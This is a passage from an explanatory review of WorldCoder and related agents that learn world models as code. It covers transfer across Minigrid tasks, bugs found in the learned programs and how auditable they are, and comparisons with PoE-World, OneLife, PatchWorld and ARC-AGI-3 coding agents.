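Tang and colleagues addressed the concern about prior knowledge by adding teleporters to Sokoban that switch off when something blocks them. WorldCoder learned this version as well. GPT-4 is very unlikely to have seen a description of that exact game. A program reproduced from memory would mispredict what happens at a teleporter, so the agent had to use its own observations to get the new rule right.

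This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that WorldCoder only retrieves a memorized copy of Sokoban, but it doesn't show that the agent would learn quickly without relevant knowledge. Walls, boxes and pushes work as before, and teleporters are common in video games. The state also lists objects by name, and GPT-4 could guess most of the rule from a name like "Teleporter". The only part it would have real trouble guessing is when the teleporters switch off.

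A harder test would replace the object names with meaningless words, or reverse familiar rules so that, for instance, keys lock doors and the agent can walk through walls. If the agent still learned within 50 actions, prior knowledge of Sokoban would be unlikely to explain its speed. If it needed 500, it would still learn from far fewer actions than PPO, and the difference would show how much the familiar names had helped.

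Twin's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence that this kind of agent can learn unfamiliar rules. But Twin uses a much stronger language model, so its success doesn't show how much GPT-4 depended on prior knowledge of Sokoban.

### Transfer through five Minigrid tasks

Once WorldCoder has a program for one task, it can start the next task with that program and change only what no longer works. Tang and colleagues tested this with a curriculum, a fixed sequence of five Minigrid tasks. Each episode takes place in a new random level, so the agent can't succeed by repeating a memorized route.

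| Task | Instruction | What is new | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Get to the green goal square | Everything | Learns from scratch |
| DoorKey | Use the key to open the door and get to the goal | Keys and doors | A few episodes |
| Unlock | Open the door | Only the goal | None |
| Fetch | Fetch a green ball | The goal and some rules | A few episodes |
| UnlockPickup | Pick up the red box | Some rules | A few episodes |

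Moving from Empty to DoorKey requires changes to the transition function. The old program already covers turning, walking and walls, but it has no rules for keys or doors. The agent has to try them out, and GPT-4 adds rules as the agent observes what happens. This is called *few-shot* generalization because it needs a small amount of new experience. Agents that kept their earlier programs solved new tasks quickly, with fewer episodes of exploration than agents that started each task from scratch.

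Unlock needs no new rules, because the agent learned how doors work in DoorKey. Only the instruction changes, and WorldCoder can follow the new one before taking a single exploratory step, which is called *zero-shot* generalization. (It still calls GPT-4, so the "zero" refers only to experience in the environment.)

The optimism constraint triggers this change. The agent's program contains a reward function for each goal it has seen, but none for "open the door", so no plan can earn a reward for that goal and the program violates the constraint. WorldCoder then prompts GPT-4 with reward functions for similar goals. In the paper's example, the new goal is to pick up a yellow box, and the prompt contains the functions for grey, purple and green boxes. These functions differ only in the color, so GPT-4 has very little left to write.

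The constraint also checks the reward function GPT-4 writes. Tang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the agent that asks GPT-4 for a new reward function whenever the goal changes but doesn't require a route to the goal. To their surprise, it struggled to follow new instructions, including on the move from DoorKey to Unlock. GPT-4 might, for example, copy too much from the old function and reward the agent for reaching the green square, which Unlock doesn't have. The simpler agent would then have no reward to plan for, whereas the full version would find that no plan succeeds and send the function back for repair before acting.

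This check can't catch every mistake. A function that rewarded the agent just for standing in front of the door would pass, and GPT-4 couldn't correct it until the agent had gone there and received no reward. The agent would lose only a few steps, but it would not have followed the instruction zero-shot.

The curriculum is a favorable test of transfer because all five tasks come from the same game engine, and Tang and colleagues chose the order to illustrate different kinds of transfer. What the agent learns about doors in one task, for example, remains true in the next. WorldCoder depends on this consistency because it never empties the replay buffer and requires a single transition function to reproduce every step in it. If doors worked differently in a later task and nothing in the state indicated the change, no program could reproduce the steps from both tasks.

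WorldCoder also stores its knowledge in a basic way. GPT-4 edits the old program, and the new version replaces it. Tang and colleagues name a shared library of reusable functions and classes as a prime target for future work. With such a library, many games could share one routine for finding the square in front of the agent. Ellis's earlier system DreamCoder already built such libraries for other kinds of problems.

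Ahmed and colleagues built an agent, TheoryCoder-2, that keeps a library of abstract actions, each defined by the conditions it requires and the effects it produces. A separate Python program predicts the individual moves. The agent learned an action for moving onto a target in a game called Labyrinth and reused it in Maze and Sokoban. It used fewer tokens than WorldCoder on those games and solved harder tasks that the baseline agents failed. TheoryCoder-2 also plans in two stages, first choosing abstract actions and then working out the moves for each, so we can't attribute its advantage over WorldCoder to the library alone.

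## Whether the learned programs stay readable and accurate in harder worlds

Tang and colleagues argue that another reason to store a world model as code is that people can audit it, because programming languages "are designed to be human-interpretable". Nobody can find a neural world model's rule about locked doors by looking through its weights, whereas the rule about blocked pushes in WorldCoder's Sokoban program is a single line with a comment above it.

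A readable program can still be wrong, and an agent may be able to edit a program that people would struggle to edit. The experiments show that the agent can edit its own code, since every refinement is an edit and the transfer between Minigrid tasks depended on these edits. They also show that the programs are correct enough for the agent to win. Tang and colleagues print several programs in full, so readers can judge their clarity, but they report no study in which people read a learned program, looked for its mistakes or changed it.

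### Checking the printed code

The final Minigrid program comes from the UnlockPickup run. In its rule for walking forward, the agent is blocked by walls, boxes, balls, keys, lava and any door that isn't open. UnlockPickup has no lava, but the code template includes the word, and GPT-4 guessed wrongly that lava blocks the agent. In Minigrid's lava levels, the agent can step onto lava, which ends the episode without a reward. In the learned program, walking into lava only wastes a step. The agent never recorded a step that could contradict this, so the program passed its checks.

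GPT-4 also removed a correct condition while revising the program. Its first version of the rule for opening doors required the agent to be carrying a key, but a later revision moved the rule into its own function and left that requirement out. As a result, a yellow ball opens a yellow door in the final program, and the program crashes when the agent tries to open a door with empty hands.

According to its comment, another function checks that no wall or door stands between the agent and the item it picks up, but it never checks any squares. The number of squares to check is set to the smaller of the horizontal and vertical distances to the item, and one of those is always 0 because the item is directly in front of the agent. The pickup rule itself excludes only doors and walls, so the program also lets the agent pick up the green goal square.

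Anyone who knows Python can find these mistakes by reading about a hundred lines of code, which supports the claim that the programs are readable. But a reader who trusted the comments would miss one of the mistakes.

The AlfWorld program is harder to follow. The function it calls for heating contains only a comment saying that an implementation similar to an earlier one "is assumed". A complete heating function appears higher up in the file under a slightly different name, but it is never called. Two cooling functions are also unused. The cooling function that the program does call looks for an object named exactly "Agent", but the robot is named "agent1" in the paper's sample trajectories. If the states use that name too, the function crashes.

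With this program, the planner can't continue a plan past the point where the robot heats an egg. Yet Tang and colleagues report that the agent completed heating tasks, so it was probably running a different version of the program then. An outside reader could hardly have noticed this discrepancy if the program had been a file of neural network weights.

### What an auditor can and can't see

The code shows what the agent predicts and what it is trying to achieve. A person can find out what the agent predicts will happen when it opens a door by reading the rule or running the function on an invented state, and can check the reward function the same way. In the UnlockPickup run, GPT-4 at first wrote code that rewarded the agent for moving closer to the box. Anyone reading the code at that point could have seen that the agent was about to pursue a reward GPT-4 had made up.

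The program doesn't show why the language model wrote each rule. Locked doors and lava appear in the same list of obstacles, although the agent had walked into a locked door and had never seen lava. An auditor could separate rules based on evidence from guesses by deleting one condition at a time and checking whether the program still reproduces the replay buffer. Deleting the lava condition would change nothing, so it must be a guess. WorldCoder doesn't run this check, but it would be easy to add.

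### Editing by a person

A person could correct the lava rule by hand, and the correction would pass the data-fit constraint because no recorded step involves lava. Other edits wouldn't last, such as a rule that a red door never opens, added to keep the agent out of a room. If the agent has already opened that door, the rule contradicts the buffer, and WorldCoder prompts GPT-4 to repair it. If the agent hasn't opened the door but the goal is behind it, the program fails the optimism constraint, and WorldCoder prompts GPT-4 to revise the program so that the agent can get through.

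WorldCoder's world model is therefore a reasonable place to correct facts but a poor place for restrictions. Those would be safer in the planner, which could exclude certain actions whatever the program predicts. Even a factual correction may not last, because nothing stops GPT-4 from dropping it in a later revision, as it dropped the condition about the key.

### Many small programs instead of one

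Sokoban and Minigrid have few rules, so a short program can cover them. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), including Tang and Ellis, moved on to two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They had come to think that writing one large program for a whole world was intractable even for Atari.

PoE-World has GPT-4o write hundreds of short programs called *experts*, each of which covers one effect. For example, one expert makes the player drift left when it stands on a conveyor belt and the agent presses nothing. The system turns each expert's output into a probability distribution and multiplies the distributions together:

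$$p(o_{t+1}\mid \text{history})\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid \text{history})^{\theta_i},$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $p_i$ is the prediction of expert $i$, and $\theta_i$ is its weight.

Suppose the player's horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or 2. One expert, with weight 1, gives a probability of 0.8 to speed 2 and 0.1 to each of the others. Another, with weight 0.5, gives 0.8 to speed 0 and 0.1 to each of the others. Multiplying the weighted predictions and rescaling gives probabilities of about 0.68 for speed 2, 0.24 for speed 0 and 0.08 for speed −2. An expert whose condition isn't met gives every value the same probability, so it has no effect.

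The system fits the experts' weights to the recorded frames and deletes any expert whose weight falls below 0.01, so it can discard a bad rule without rewriting the others. The experts also receive the whole history and can use information that a single frame doesn't show, such as how long the player has been falling.

For the comparison, WorldCoder and PoE-World both started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and could spend $20 on language-model calls. Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave WorldCoder new prompts and PoE-World's planner, so the comparison is between two ways of writing a model and provides little evidence about how WorldCoder explores on its own. The altered games in the table have more balls and opponents, or a rearranged map.

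| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's in a game to 21, so PoE-World still lost by about 12 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, a positive score means the player reached the key. The score of 100 overstates PoE-World's reliability because Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran the planner several times on the same starting model and counted the repeats as training. Over nine tries, the agent got the key five times in the original game and four times in the altered one.

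WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, compared with more than 4,000 for PoE-World's. It had no rules tying the player to platforms and ladders, so in the model the player could "fly" around the map. It also predicted bullets that don't exist in the game. On random frames from the game, WorldCoder's program exactly predicted the next observation 10% of the time, compared with 31% for PoE-World's.

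An accuracy of 31% was still enough for some plans to succeed, partly because PoE-World also learns constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are not level with the top of a conveyor belt. Without these constraints, accuracy barely changed, at 30%, but the agent got the key in only two of nine tries, so a few kinds of error apparently cause most plan failures.

### A world with chance in it

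In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested WorldCoder, which assumes a deterministic world, in a game where zombies and other creatures move partly at random. The game, Crafter-OO, is their version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. They rebuilt it so that a program can read its full state.

In Khan and colleagues' main test, each model had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates. The others were copies of the true state with an illegal change, such as a tool made without the required materials. WorldCoder ranked the true state first 0.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random guessing and 18.7% for their own system, OneLife.

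WorldCoder could hardly have succeeded at this, because a deterministic program predicts exactly one next state and is correct only if every detail is right. If six creatures each moved in one of four directions at random, the best deterministic program would predict all six moves correctly only once in 4,096 steps on average. Refinement makes the problem worse, because a single zombie that happens to step away counts as a counterexample to a correct rule that zombies chase the player.

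WorldCoder did learn something about Crafter-OO, although the ranking test gives no partial credit for nearly correct predictions. Turning WorldCoder's predicted states into the true ones took about 27 edits on average, compared with 122 for the random model and 9 for OneLife.

OneLife also combines many small weighted programs, called laws. Each law has a *precondition*, which determines when it applies, and an *effect*, which gives probabilities for the few values it changes. Only the laws that apply at a given step contribute to the prediction. OneLife's score of 18.7% means it still preferred an illegal state more than four times out of five. But in three planning tests, including one of whether to make a sword before fighting zombies, it correctly predicted which of two plans would work better.

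### Reading thousands of lines

A single expert or law is easier to read than most of WorldCoder's functions, but it is hard to work out what hundreds of them predict together. A reader can't tell what the model predicts from the rule for jumping from a platform alone, because other experts may affect the same speed and their weights decide the outcome. Deleting a bad rule is simple, but the system fitted the remaining weights with that rule in place, so other predictions may shift too.

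OneLife's preconditions help with this, because software can list the laws that apply in a given situation, and a person has to read only those. The weights are harder to interpret, but they may not be essential. When Khan and colleagues removed them, the share of true states ranked first fell from 18.7% to 13.0%, while the number of edits stayed at about 9. If people need to check the model, a less accurate version without weights might be better.

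WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge was much less accurate than PoE-World's, but it had fewer than 100 lines, so a reader could soon see that no rule kept the player on the ground. A missing rule would be much harder to spot in PoE-World's 4,000 lines, and people would probably have to rely on running test cases, as they do with other large software. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest using software-testing methods to guide exploration too, since an agent that explores its world is in effect testing its program.

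### Worlds described in text

WorldCoder received a clean list of objects, but many language-model agents get only text. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared ways of learning Python world models from text alone in seven environments, including AlfWorld, a shopping site and the word game Wordle. Text leaves out a lot. For example, a description of a kitchen may mention a closed drawer but not its contents. PatchWorld's programs therefore keep a *belief state*, a running record of what the agent has learned, and correct it after each observation.

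Bai and colleagues adapted WorldCoder to this setting and measured how closely each world model's predicted text matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also used each world model in the same agent, where a language model proposed several actions, the world model predicted the result of each, and the language model chose one. All the results below except Word2World's come from the same language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

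| World model | Match with the real text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | – | 74.4% |
| WorldCoder | 0.63 | 64.4% |
| PatchWorld, basic version | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| PatchWorld with a table of remembered texts | 0.69 | 72.9% |
| Word2World, a neural text predictor | 0.85 | 63.5% |

The agent did worse with WorldCoder's predictions than with no world model. The largest drop was in TextCraft, a crafting game, where its success rate fell from 93.8% to 67.7%. More accurate text didn't lead to better decisions. The agent completed the fewest tasks with Word2World, whose predictions matched the real text best. Much of the wording in these environments is the same whichever action the agent takes, so a model can score well on wording and still fail to predict the one difference that should decide the agent's choice.

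PatchWorld scored slightly higher than ReAct overall, but only because of one environment, Maze, where it scored 100% and ReAct scored 83.3%. On the other six environments, ReAct did slightly better on average. Every Maze score in the comparison is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that there were very few test mazes. The results are stronger evidence that a poor world model hurts an agent than that a good one helps.

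### Coding agents and unknown games

By 2026, language models could manage much of WorldCoder's loop themselves. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a folder of empty Python templates and had it play the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Codex wrote a model of each game, tested it against every recorded observation, and planned with it. Another program carried out the plan and stopped as soon as the game differed from the model's prediction. Periodically, a script prompted Codex to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules.

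With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 games and scored 58.12% on average. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41.29%. The score depends on completing more levels and using fewer actions, relative to first-time human players. These were strong results when the paper appeared in May, since the best general-purpose models had scored below 1% in March. But the agent combined several ideas, and it was unclear which of them mattered.

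Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this in July with four versions of a simpler agent. The first kept a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a runnable model, the third added the requests to simplify, and the fourth added exact checks against the record, along with templates and checking programs. Each version played all 25 games once with each model, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at each of two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 400 runs.

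The version with every component performed best in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, but used substantially more resources. Requiring a runnable world model didn't always help by itself. With GPT-5.5, at both levels of effort, the agent that kept only a written description beat the one that also had to maintain a program. Requests to simplify helped in three of the four settings. Using a stronger language model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than any of these components.

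All four agents could run Python, so even the one with a written description could write a short program. The study therefore tests whether an agent should have to maintain a full model and doesn't show what would happen without code. It also never tests checking without simplification, so checking alone may not explain the benefit of the last version.

Rodionov then ran two of the versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Twin uses. The version with every component completed all the public levels at the two highest effort settings, using fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. At the highest setting, the version with only a written description also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games, so its training data may have included them, and Rodionov didn't test it on hidden games.

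These results weaken the performance argument for requiring a program, at least with the strongest models and plenty of reasoning. A program is still useful for auditing, because people can replay the recorded observations through it to find where it is wrong. A written description is easier to read than Python, but it can't be checked this way. Rodionov also points out that passing such a replay shows only that a program agrees with past observations, as the lava rule in the Minigrid program illustrates.
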